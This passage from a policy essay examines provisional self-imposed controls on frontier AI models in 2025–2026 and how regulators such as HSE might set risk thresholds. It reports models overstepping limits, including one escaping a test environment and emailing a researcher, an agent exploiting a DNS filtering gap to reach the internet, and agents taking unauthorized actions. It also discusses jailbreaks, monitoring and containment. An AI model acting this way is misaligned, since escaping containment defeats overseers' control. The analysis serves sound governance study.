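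Separating scrutiny from restriction partly resolves the problem. A scenario that nobody can yet support in detail may still justify research, incident reporting and outside testing, which cost relatively little and could show whether the missing steps are possible. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour gathering such evidence. This would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect the decisive evidence to arrive with the disaster itself. They want an international halt to the development of more capable AI.

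## Provisional controls on frontier AI

Several times, AI companies have restricted a model, or put off building one, before they knew how dangerous it was. In the four cases below, from May 2025 to November 2026, a company imposed the control on itself, and in most cases the company also decided when to relax it.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules, tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds, one of which concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards if it reached this threshold, or if Anthropic could not yet show that the model was well below it. The policy therefore favoured precaution when a model's capabilities were uncertain.

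Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but expected that a later model soon might. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing the safeguards in advance. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied them without having settled whether the model had reached the threshold that required them.

The safeguards against misuse were narrow. Classifiers, AI systems trained to recognise dangerous content, checked users' questions and the model's answers, and blocked detailed help with such weapons. They were not designed to block isolated facts that anyone could look up, such as the formula of the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic also exempted some users from the classifiers.

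Other safeguards protected the model's weights from theft. One capped the rate at which data could leave the secure systems, which works because the weights are so large. If they take up 2 terabytes, a thief who could send out 100 megabytes a second would copy them in less than six hours. At 1 megabyte a second, the theft would take 23 days, and somebody would probably notice.

Anthropic wrote that it would continue testing Opus 4 and "may remove or adjust" the safeguards if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. This condition addressed the right uncertainty, but the announcement gave no date for a decision and no test score that would settle it. Within months, the provisional precaution had become normal practice. Anthropic released more capable models under the same standard, such as Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the question about Opus 4 lost most of its importance.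 Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December OpenAI was also planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at hacking. In internal tests it had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. An early version had escaped from a closed test environment and emailed the researcher in charge. Anthropic gave about 50 vetted partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

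Defenders need to find flaws to repair them, while attackers also have to exploit them. That is a reason to restrict help with exploiting flaws more tightly than help with finding them.

In April Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This implied that wider release depended on adequate safeguards, but left open how anyone would measure adequacy. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. ITPro reported that when classifiers detected a high-risk request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Only vetted partners could use the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.

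Anthropic had some outside evidence for this decision. The US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a method of obtaining a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any company.

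Within days of the release, users objected that Anthropic was quietly downgrading some of their requests, and the company changed the practice (Fortune, 2026). On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the order to Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. The Next Web instead mentions a technique published on the social network X two days earlier. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could also find them.

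The government first allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026), and removed the order's remaining restrictions on 30 June. Tom's Hardware reported that by then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that a US government testing centre had reviewed the safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. Another developer facing a similar order would therefore not know what it had to do.

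Anthropic has since eased the filtering a little. Its later model Claude Opus 5 passes suspected cyber requests to the older model less often than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. But Anthropic also kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, so the lighter filter does not necessarily mean that Fable 5's was too strict.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's pause followed a failure during training. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. The agent used the gap to reach a public chatbot on the live internet.

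OpenAI's safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model did reach the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but this was of little use because the automatic shutdown did not work, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

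OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company would resume once it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and had done more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break the system. Engineers can check whether they have closed a known gap. The red-teaming condition was much looser because, read literally, it required more tests but no particular result.

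The pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI published its new terms in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, while OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). OpenAI also reviews a model before its staff start using it and again before release.

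The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. If detection took as long as it did in September, a model could still be online for a quarter of an hour. Removing the internet connection is therefore probably the more important change.

This was OpenAI's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In August it had suspended its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cyber test. The changes it made then did not prevent the September breach, so fixing one known gap may not be enough to justify resuming training.

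### Anthropic's November delays

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 contained two controls that news reports sometimes treated as one. One delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The other paused the general release of new frontier models that Anthropic had already trained.

The training delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. Its main purpose was to give Anthropic time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably its behaviour matches what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. An earlier pause at Anthropic had followed three incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions. The November delay was closer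 to precaution in HSE's sense because it rested on an expectation about a model that did not yet exist.

Anthropic paused the release because it had found that its classifiers for detecting misuse were below the standard that more capable models required, and it would wait until they improved. It also limited its employees' use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

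CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with its progress by January. So Anthropic has a date for reconsidering the delay but has published no standard for what would satisfy it. Both controls were still in force in early December.

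The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

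Six weeks could be enough for Anthropic to install better protection against theft, so the delay should be judged mainly by what the company has changed by January. If the purpose were to slow AI down, two to three days would be a poor result.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors did not seem alarmed by the cost. Lifland and his colleagues think much longer delays are necessary. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

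### Who decided, and by what standard

The table compares the conditions for relaxing each control, and includes the US government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Control | Condition known in advance | Measurable | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 4 | Yes: a finding that the model was below the threshold | Partly, through capability tests | Anthropic |
| Restriction of Mythos Preview | Only implied: adequate safeguards | No stated level | Anthropic, after outside testing |
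| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not public | Not public | The Commerce Department, after a government review |
| OpenAI's September pause | Yes, within a week of the breach | The repair was; the extra testing was not | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's training delay | A minimum length, then "satisfied" | No | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's release pause | Yes: better misuse classifiers | It could be, but Anthropic gave no figure | Anthropic |

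OpenAI's repair of the filtering gap was the clearest condition, though it was also the narrowest because it concerned a single known fault. The government's order was the only control that an outside body could keep in place against the developer's wishes, but its condition was the least transparent.

Anthropic now lets evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, according to CyberScoop. They could tell Anthropic in January that they disagree with its assessment, but Anthropic would still decide whether to resume training.

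### Changing the thresholds

A condition fixed in advance does little to constrain a company that can easily rewrite it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a promise never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. The company then replaced this with a commitment to match its competitors' safety efforts, according to The Next Web. PC Gamer reported that it also committed to introducing safeguards and publishing evaluations. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections.

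The revised policy still provides for delay while Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. The delay would end when the company has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or when it loses its lead. A rival's progress could therefore end the delay even if nobody had learned anything new about the risk.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which defends the change, argues that "it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but that not every policy should be hard to change. Knowledge of AI changes quickly, and a rigid promise could commit a company to measures that do not help. This is a fair point, but Anthropic can change its policy without anyone outside the company agreeing that the reason is good.

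OpenAI has kept similar freedom. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, says the company will continue to "use and evolve" its separate Preparedness Framework, the source of the "High" and "Critical" risk levels. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework let OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided it announced the change publicly.

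eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its rules in August 2026 as its models approached the "Critical" level for cyber risk. On 1 September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to which OpenAI gave that rating, and OpenAI planned to release it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI had good reasons to revise rules it had written before anyone had seen such a model. But a company is under the greatest pressure to weaken a rule when the rule would hold back a finished product. An outside body could reduce this risk by approving changes, or by requiring a delay before they apply to an existing model.

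### Why evidence for relaxing controls is hard to get

AI models can change faster than a normal review cycle. Anthropic went from withholding Mythos Preview to selling Fable 5 in nine weeks, so even a six-month review might examine a model that few people still use. A regulator could attach the control to a capability, such as breaking into a defended network, so that it carried over from one model to the next. The regulator would still need new evidence for each model, because a finding that Opus 4 was below the weapons threshold would not have shown whether Opus 4.5 was.

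Failed attempts to defeat a safeguard are also weaker evidence than they look. Suppose testers work for 3,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. If discoveries happen at random at a steady rate, this shows with 95% confidence that equally skilled people would average fewer than one per 1,000 hours. If outsiders spend 100,000 hours a month trying once the model is public, the test result is consistent with almost 100 discoveries a month. Most outsiders are less skilled than professional testers, but there are many more of them and they can share what they find.

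Testing can be dangerous too. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had deliberately weakened its agents' safeguards. After its own incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI's September pause also covered evaluations. These pauses were sensible, but they stopped the work that could show whether a model was safe to release.

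A restricted model's clean record is also hard to interpret, because the restriction may have prevented misuse or may have been unnecessary. The best comparison would be an unrestricted model of similar ability. For example, when open-weight models reach the level of Mythos Preview, investigators could check whether attacks increase and what the attackers use. A large increase would support keeping similar controls on hosted models, and little change would support relaxing them. Either result would come too late to inform a decision about those open-weight models.

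Useful evidence for Anthropic's release pause would include the share of dangerous requests that the new classifiers block, the share of legitimate requests they block by mistake, and how long outside testers need to get round them. Anthropic could publish target figures before running the tests. Lifland and his colleagues doubt that targets could remove the need for judgement, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature. But published targets would at least show whether the company had changed its standard after seeing the results.

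### Decisions that cannot be reversed

A company that runs a model on its own computers can restore a control quickly. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and announced the same day that it was shutting off both models. Nobody could have shut them off if their weights had been public. A thief who copied the weights could also run the model without the classifiers, so theft is as irreversible as publication. This is a good reason to improve security before training creates weights to steal.

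A calculation shows how much irreversibility matters. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being seriously harmful. If it is safe, releasing it brings 20 units of benefit. If it is harmful, releasing the weights causes a loss of 100 units, but a company that only hosts the model can withdraw it after a loss of 10. Waiting three months for a test loses 5 units, and the test never flags a safe model as harmful.

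| | Release now | Wait for a test that always detects the harm | Wait for a test that detects it 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Host the model | 17 | 13 | 12.3 |

With public weights, waiting is worthwhile for the good test but not for the poor one. With a hosted model, releasing at once is the best choice in this example, because the company can limit the damage by withdrawing the model. That conclusion depends on early harm being small. A hosted model that helped someone make a biological weapon could do most of its damage before the company noticed, and withdrawing it would not undo that.

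Companies can relax controls on hosted models in steps, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and learn from each step. They cannot do this when they publish a model's weights, so they need stronger evidence beforehand.

### The cost of restricting for too long

Restrictions on AI can also make people less safe. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the world is in a brief "defender's window", when advanced AI can help defenders repair software before attackers everywhere have equally good tools. Defenders who do not get access during this period lose some of that advantage. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, attackers could expect to download a model comparable to Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. After that, withholding Mythos Preview would do little to stop attackers and would still deprive defenders of a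 useful tool.

Even when the model is available, filters can block legitimate requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly block 99 and wrongly block 999. Many of the wrongly blocked requests could come from security staff, whose ordinary work resembles hacking. Fable 5's users had complained that its safeguards were too broad before Anthropic tightened them in June. The new classifier was likely to produce more false alarms, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

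OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access, so they have an interest in keeping restrictions short. Their argument about defenders is still reasonable, but it supports early access for defenders more strongly than release to everyone. Project Glasswing provided early access, but only to about 50 organisations. A small hospital is unlikely to be among them, but it would benefit if its software suppliers were included and fixed their products, and its staff installed the updates.

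## Which parts of the approach transfer to frontier AI

R2P2 assumes there is a regulator. HSE picks the scenario, weighs societal concerns, proposes the control and answers to ministers and Parliament, while a duty holder mostly has to meet the resulting standard. Frontier AI developers do most of both jobs. Anthropic, for example, set the terms of its own training delay and will judge in January whether it has done enough to end the delay.

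Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that companies already implicitly decide how much risk society accepts when they develop and release models. They thought regulators had the most legitimacy to make that decision. Developers partly agree. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation by August 2026, according to the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). In September, ARI and more than a dozen other organisations urged US Senate leaders to let the government set binding standards, arguing that companies control how far voluntary transparency goes.

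### HSE's position on AI

HSE published an outline of its approach to AI in January 2026, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). HSE holds that existing law applies to AI as it does to any other technology, because the 1974 Act sets objectives without saying how to meet them. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risk and control it so far as is reasonably practicable, and HSE expects this to include cyber security threats. HSE hopes that AI risk will eventually stop being novel, so that employers can manage it like any other risk.

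HSE is mainly interested in AI as workplace equipment. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes HSE's study of about 250 examples, in which AI was used for maintenance, safety management, controlling machinery and plant, and monitoring workers. HSE's plans for 2026/27 include guidance on how the law applies to AI and research on how relying on AI affects people's performance at major hazard sites. The statement does not mention frontier models or the companies that train them. If a chemical plant lets an AI system adjust a reactor, HSE clearly has a say in how the plant uses the system, but its role in how the developer trained it is much less clear.

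Section 6 of the Act places duties on anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work, and the Government has told Parliament that it applies to AI software (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*). The supplier must do whatever testing is necessary to ensure safety, but it devises the tests itself, roughly as AI developers do now. Section 6 would not help much against a criminal who uses a chatbot at home.

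### Could section 3 reach a developer in Britain?

The wider duty in section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to conduct its undertaking so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside its workforce to risks to their health or safety. The section contains no limit on the technology involved or on how near those people must be.

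A developer that tested a dangerous model in Britain would meet several parts of this definition without much argument. Google DeepMind, for instance, employs people at its London headquarters. Testing models would very likely count as part of its undertaking, since the Court of Appeal held in *Regina v Associated Octel Ltd* (1994) that even cleaning and maintenance by outside contractors could count as part of a company's undertaking. Under the Science Museum ruling, "risks" means the possibility of danger. If AI agents being tested in London broke into a hospital's computers, a prosecution would at least be arguable.

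The duty seems harder to apply in other cases. It protects health and safety, so an attack used only to steal money would fall outside it. The Act applies mainly to activities in Great Britain, so it would be difficult to apply to a model that a company trained and tested in California, even if the model hurt someone in Leeds. It is also unclear whether a customer's misuse of a model months after its release would count as a result of how the developer conducted its undertaking.

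Prosecutors would then have to prove the risk. CMS's *R v Chargot* explains that the House of Lords said the risk must be one that a reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, and that an accident can itself be evidence of it. If a harm is only conjectured, there is no accident to use as evidence. New Law Journal's *R v Porter* (2008) adds that no objective test separates a real risk from a fanciful one, so a jury has to weigh the circumstances. In the electric gate case, according to the judgment published by the National Archives, the prosecution cited both the boy's death and breaches of regulations, British and European standards and codes of practice. A prosecutor of an AI developer would have far fewer recognised standards to cite.

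HSE might not want the case anyway. In its enforcement policy, *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974*, HSE gives high priority to areas such as construction and nuclear power and generally less to others. It also tells inspectors to ask which authority knows most about the risk, and for language models that is probably AISI rather than HSE.

Section 3 could therefore serve as a fallback after an incident, but it does not make anyone responsible for choosing a scenario beforehand. Ministers could create that responsibility through new legislation, and HSE lists changing technology, new evidence of risk and public concern among the things that can prompt a review of the law.

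### Proposals for risk thresholds and ALARP

Koessler and colleagues distinguished risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example by capping how many percentage points a model's release may add to the chance of a given amount of cyber damage. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, at which extra safeguards become necessary. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because capability is easier to measure than risk.

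One argument for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm itself. They also let a company compare dangers, so that it does not accidentally become much stricter about biology than about hacking. Fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, and a company could exploit the uncertainty to produce a low figure. One remedy is to divide the risk into steps and give each step to different assessors. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Someone who assesses only one step cannot easily tell which answer would get the model approved.

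ALARP would apply between two risk thresholds, as it does in R2P2. Koessler and colleagues also reported the criticism that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

Companies have mostly adopted the capability half of the proposal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, and every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) objected that such thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors, such as who might attack and how. This makes it hard to justify a particular safeguard or decide how strong it should be.

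Others have tried to define the harms more directly. According to Ziosi and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covered deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applied ALARP to complex models in safety-critical engineering, where a duty holder weighs the expected harm from a model's errors against its benefits. This is easier to do there than for frontier AI because the engineer knows what the model is for.

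Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, applied ALARP to safety cases for frontier AI. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They noted that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite, and suggested that ALARP eases the problem. But the gross disproportion test doesn't work with an unlimited loss, so someone has to limit the loss assumed in the scenario before ALARP can help.

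Their argument about timing is stronger. Engineers can make the case that an aircraft engine is safe by pointing to decisions they made throughout its design, and bird-strike tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticised AI safety cases that consist mostly of testing a finished model and finding nothing wrong. A regulator that followed their advice would question a developer about its training data and methods long before release.

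### What R2P2 can take for granted

HSE's method works well in established industries partly because it can rely on conditions that frontier AI meets only in places.

The first is good practice, which usually spares an employer from calculating risks. AI developers have common practices, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that they should publish and follow safety frameworks. But the existing frameworks scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve of them between 8% and 35%, with a median of 18%. One developer scored 4% on setting a risk tolerance because its framework referred to "appropriate" or "acceptable" risk without specifying a level. If a regulator recognised these frameworks as good practice in HSE's sense, it would excuse companies from a risk calculation that nobody had done. Standards borrowed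 from other fields are more useful. Computer security has well-tested ways to guard valuable files and restrict access, which developers can apply to model weights, but they have much less to borrow for making a model's goals reliable.

Regulators usually set a limit by comparison with similar hazards. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, and many use 1 in a million a year for the risk to an individual. Limits for large accidents vary far more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the accepted frequency ranges from 1 in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The limit for AI could therefore differ by a factor of 100,000, depending on which of these limits a regulator copies.

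The unit used for a risk limit also matters. Aviation sets limits per flight-hour, and nuclear power sets them per reactor-year. If the limit for an AI disaster were 1 in 10,000 per model per year, and companies were running 50 models with independent risks, the total risk could be about 1 in 200 per year.

AI developers often compare a new model with a baseline such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warned that this can hide a steady rise in total risk, because the baseline keeps moving. Koessler and colleagues described a worse version, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Past accidents and attacks are still useful for writing scenarios, but they do not show how much risk from AI is tolerable.

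HSE can also call on inspectors who understand the plant. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold intelligence about attackers and weak points in infrastructure.

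This gap is probably the easiest to fill, since governments can hire people and require access. OpenAI's blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, oversee assessments before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that this requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also thought that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run testing might be faster and more independent than building a new private industry of assessors. AISI's work on Zero Energy suggests that a public body can do such testing.

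HSE can count the people who live near a chemical works. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. Harm from an AI model could occur anywhere, so Koessler and colleagues thought a risk threshold might not need a territorial limit. Responsibility is also hard to assign to a single company, because one company may adapt another's model and sell it to a third.

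Before release, though, the computers on which the developer trains, tests and uses a model are something like a site. One company controls access, and an inspector could visit. OpenAI's agents got out of such a site more than once in 2026, but safety regulators know how to approach poor containment. Once a company publishes the weights, inspectors no longer have a site to visit.

The last condition is that somebody can work out what a control would cost. Many controls on AI meet it, including outside testing, monitoring and better security. A regulator could ask whether the costs of these controls are grossly disproportionate to a stated risk, although the break-even calculation still needs a range for the likelihood. A long pause or a ban is different, because its main drawback is that people would go without the benefits of AI.

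Shipping regulators faced a similar problem and used aviation to estimate how much benefit should accompany each death risked, measuring benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues pointed out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific advances. Revenue could also exaggerate what society loses when a model is delayed. If a developer expects $12 billion a year from a model, a two-month delay loses it up to $2 billion. But if customers who account for three-quarters of that revenue get the same value from a rival's model, society's loss on this measure is about $500 million. Neither figure would include the effect of a medical discovery arriving two months late. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits such decisions. They mention an alternative from climate planning, which tests each option against many plausible futures, but its value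 for frontier AI is largely unknown.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

In a briefing, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the risks of frontier models as speculative and remote for now but possibly catastrophic, and asked how legislators should weigh them. Southwood's group had faced much the same question about BSE.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Their recommendations included testing models before release, making companies disclose more about safety, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers. The best argument for this approach is that a rule based on a guess may target the wrong danger, be hard to remove and occupy people who could have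 worked on a real danger.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They pointed out that defenders of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. Their first priority was rules that help people discover risks, and they listed 15 goals for such rules, including a register of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

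The two groups agree on much of the immediate programme and differ mainly on how much evidence a government needs before it restricts anything. Bommasani's side can argue that nobody can show that a restriction would prevent a harm nobody understands. Casper's side can answer that harms are sometimes poorly understood because people haven't looked into them, as happened during the BSE crisis. HSE's test would let a regulator act on a sound, reviewed theory, which is closer to Casper's position.

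Other critics object to precaution itself. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer argued that if a society bases policy on worst-case scenarios, the best outcomes will never happen. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin made a similar case about AI for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in 2019. Their strongest point is that nobody can identify the people harmed by delay, such as patients whom an earlier drug would have saved, so officials hear much more about accidents than about missed cures. Fingleton's reactor filters are a good example of expensive caution that achieved almost nothing.

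Defenders of precaution can reply that HSE rarely bans anything, and that carbon nanotubes stayed in use under strict controls. Critics of precaution usually prefer to correct harms after they appear. That works for a biased recruitment tool, which the employer can switch off, but would not work for an engineered epidemic or for model weights that thousands of people have already copied.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in American debate after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, most noticeably among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Evidence changed policy, as Bommasani and colleagues would hope. But much of that evidence came from a company that chose to publish it, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory.

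### Who could turn public worry into duties

Polls show considerable unease about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a British survey the same year by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a newer poll which found that American voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. That support does not show how long a delay voters would accept or what they would give up for it.

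The November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, are harder to interpret. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also thought pro-safety campaign groups had done well and the industry's poorly.

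HSE would treat these concerns differently from one another. Children's safety resembles the concern behind the licensing of activity centres after Lyme Bay. Job losses and electricity bills are questions for elected politicians, and are weak grounds for a strict limit on what models know about viruses. A regulator who combined all of them into a general public demand for precaution would make the mistake that Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen warned about.

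Someone therefore has to separate the concerns and assign a suitable duty to each. After Lyme Bay, the Health and Safety Commission did this by consulting on a specific licensing plan, which ministers and Parliament then put into law. Under its statement on AI, HSE has no such task for frontier models. In the United States, the states moved first, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Duties to publish a framework and report incidents are useful, but they largely leave the company to decide what level of risk is tolerable.

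### The bills and the White House commitments

Three bills in Congress would go further. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI).

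| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks models or companies | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Internal safety teams and outside audits |
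| Legal force if adopted | Binding | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |
| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan, with no Republican co-leader | Signed on 29 September |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to supplying the regulator that R2P2 assumes, because public officials would set the standard and do the testing. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It goes well beyond R2P2 by letting CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. These powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. HSE controls hazards, but it does not normally decide how fast an industry may improve its products.

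The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in the middle of 2027, those measures would start around the end of 2028. In 2026, about four months separated a model that always failed AISI's hardest network test from one that always passed it.

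The MONITOR Act would give existing practice a legal basis. ARI said in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. The June order against Fable 5 didn't specify them either. Under a licensing law, a developer could at least expect to know what criteria it had to meet.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the original bill on 23 July, with sponsors from both parties. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The revised bill keeps stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still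 talking.

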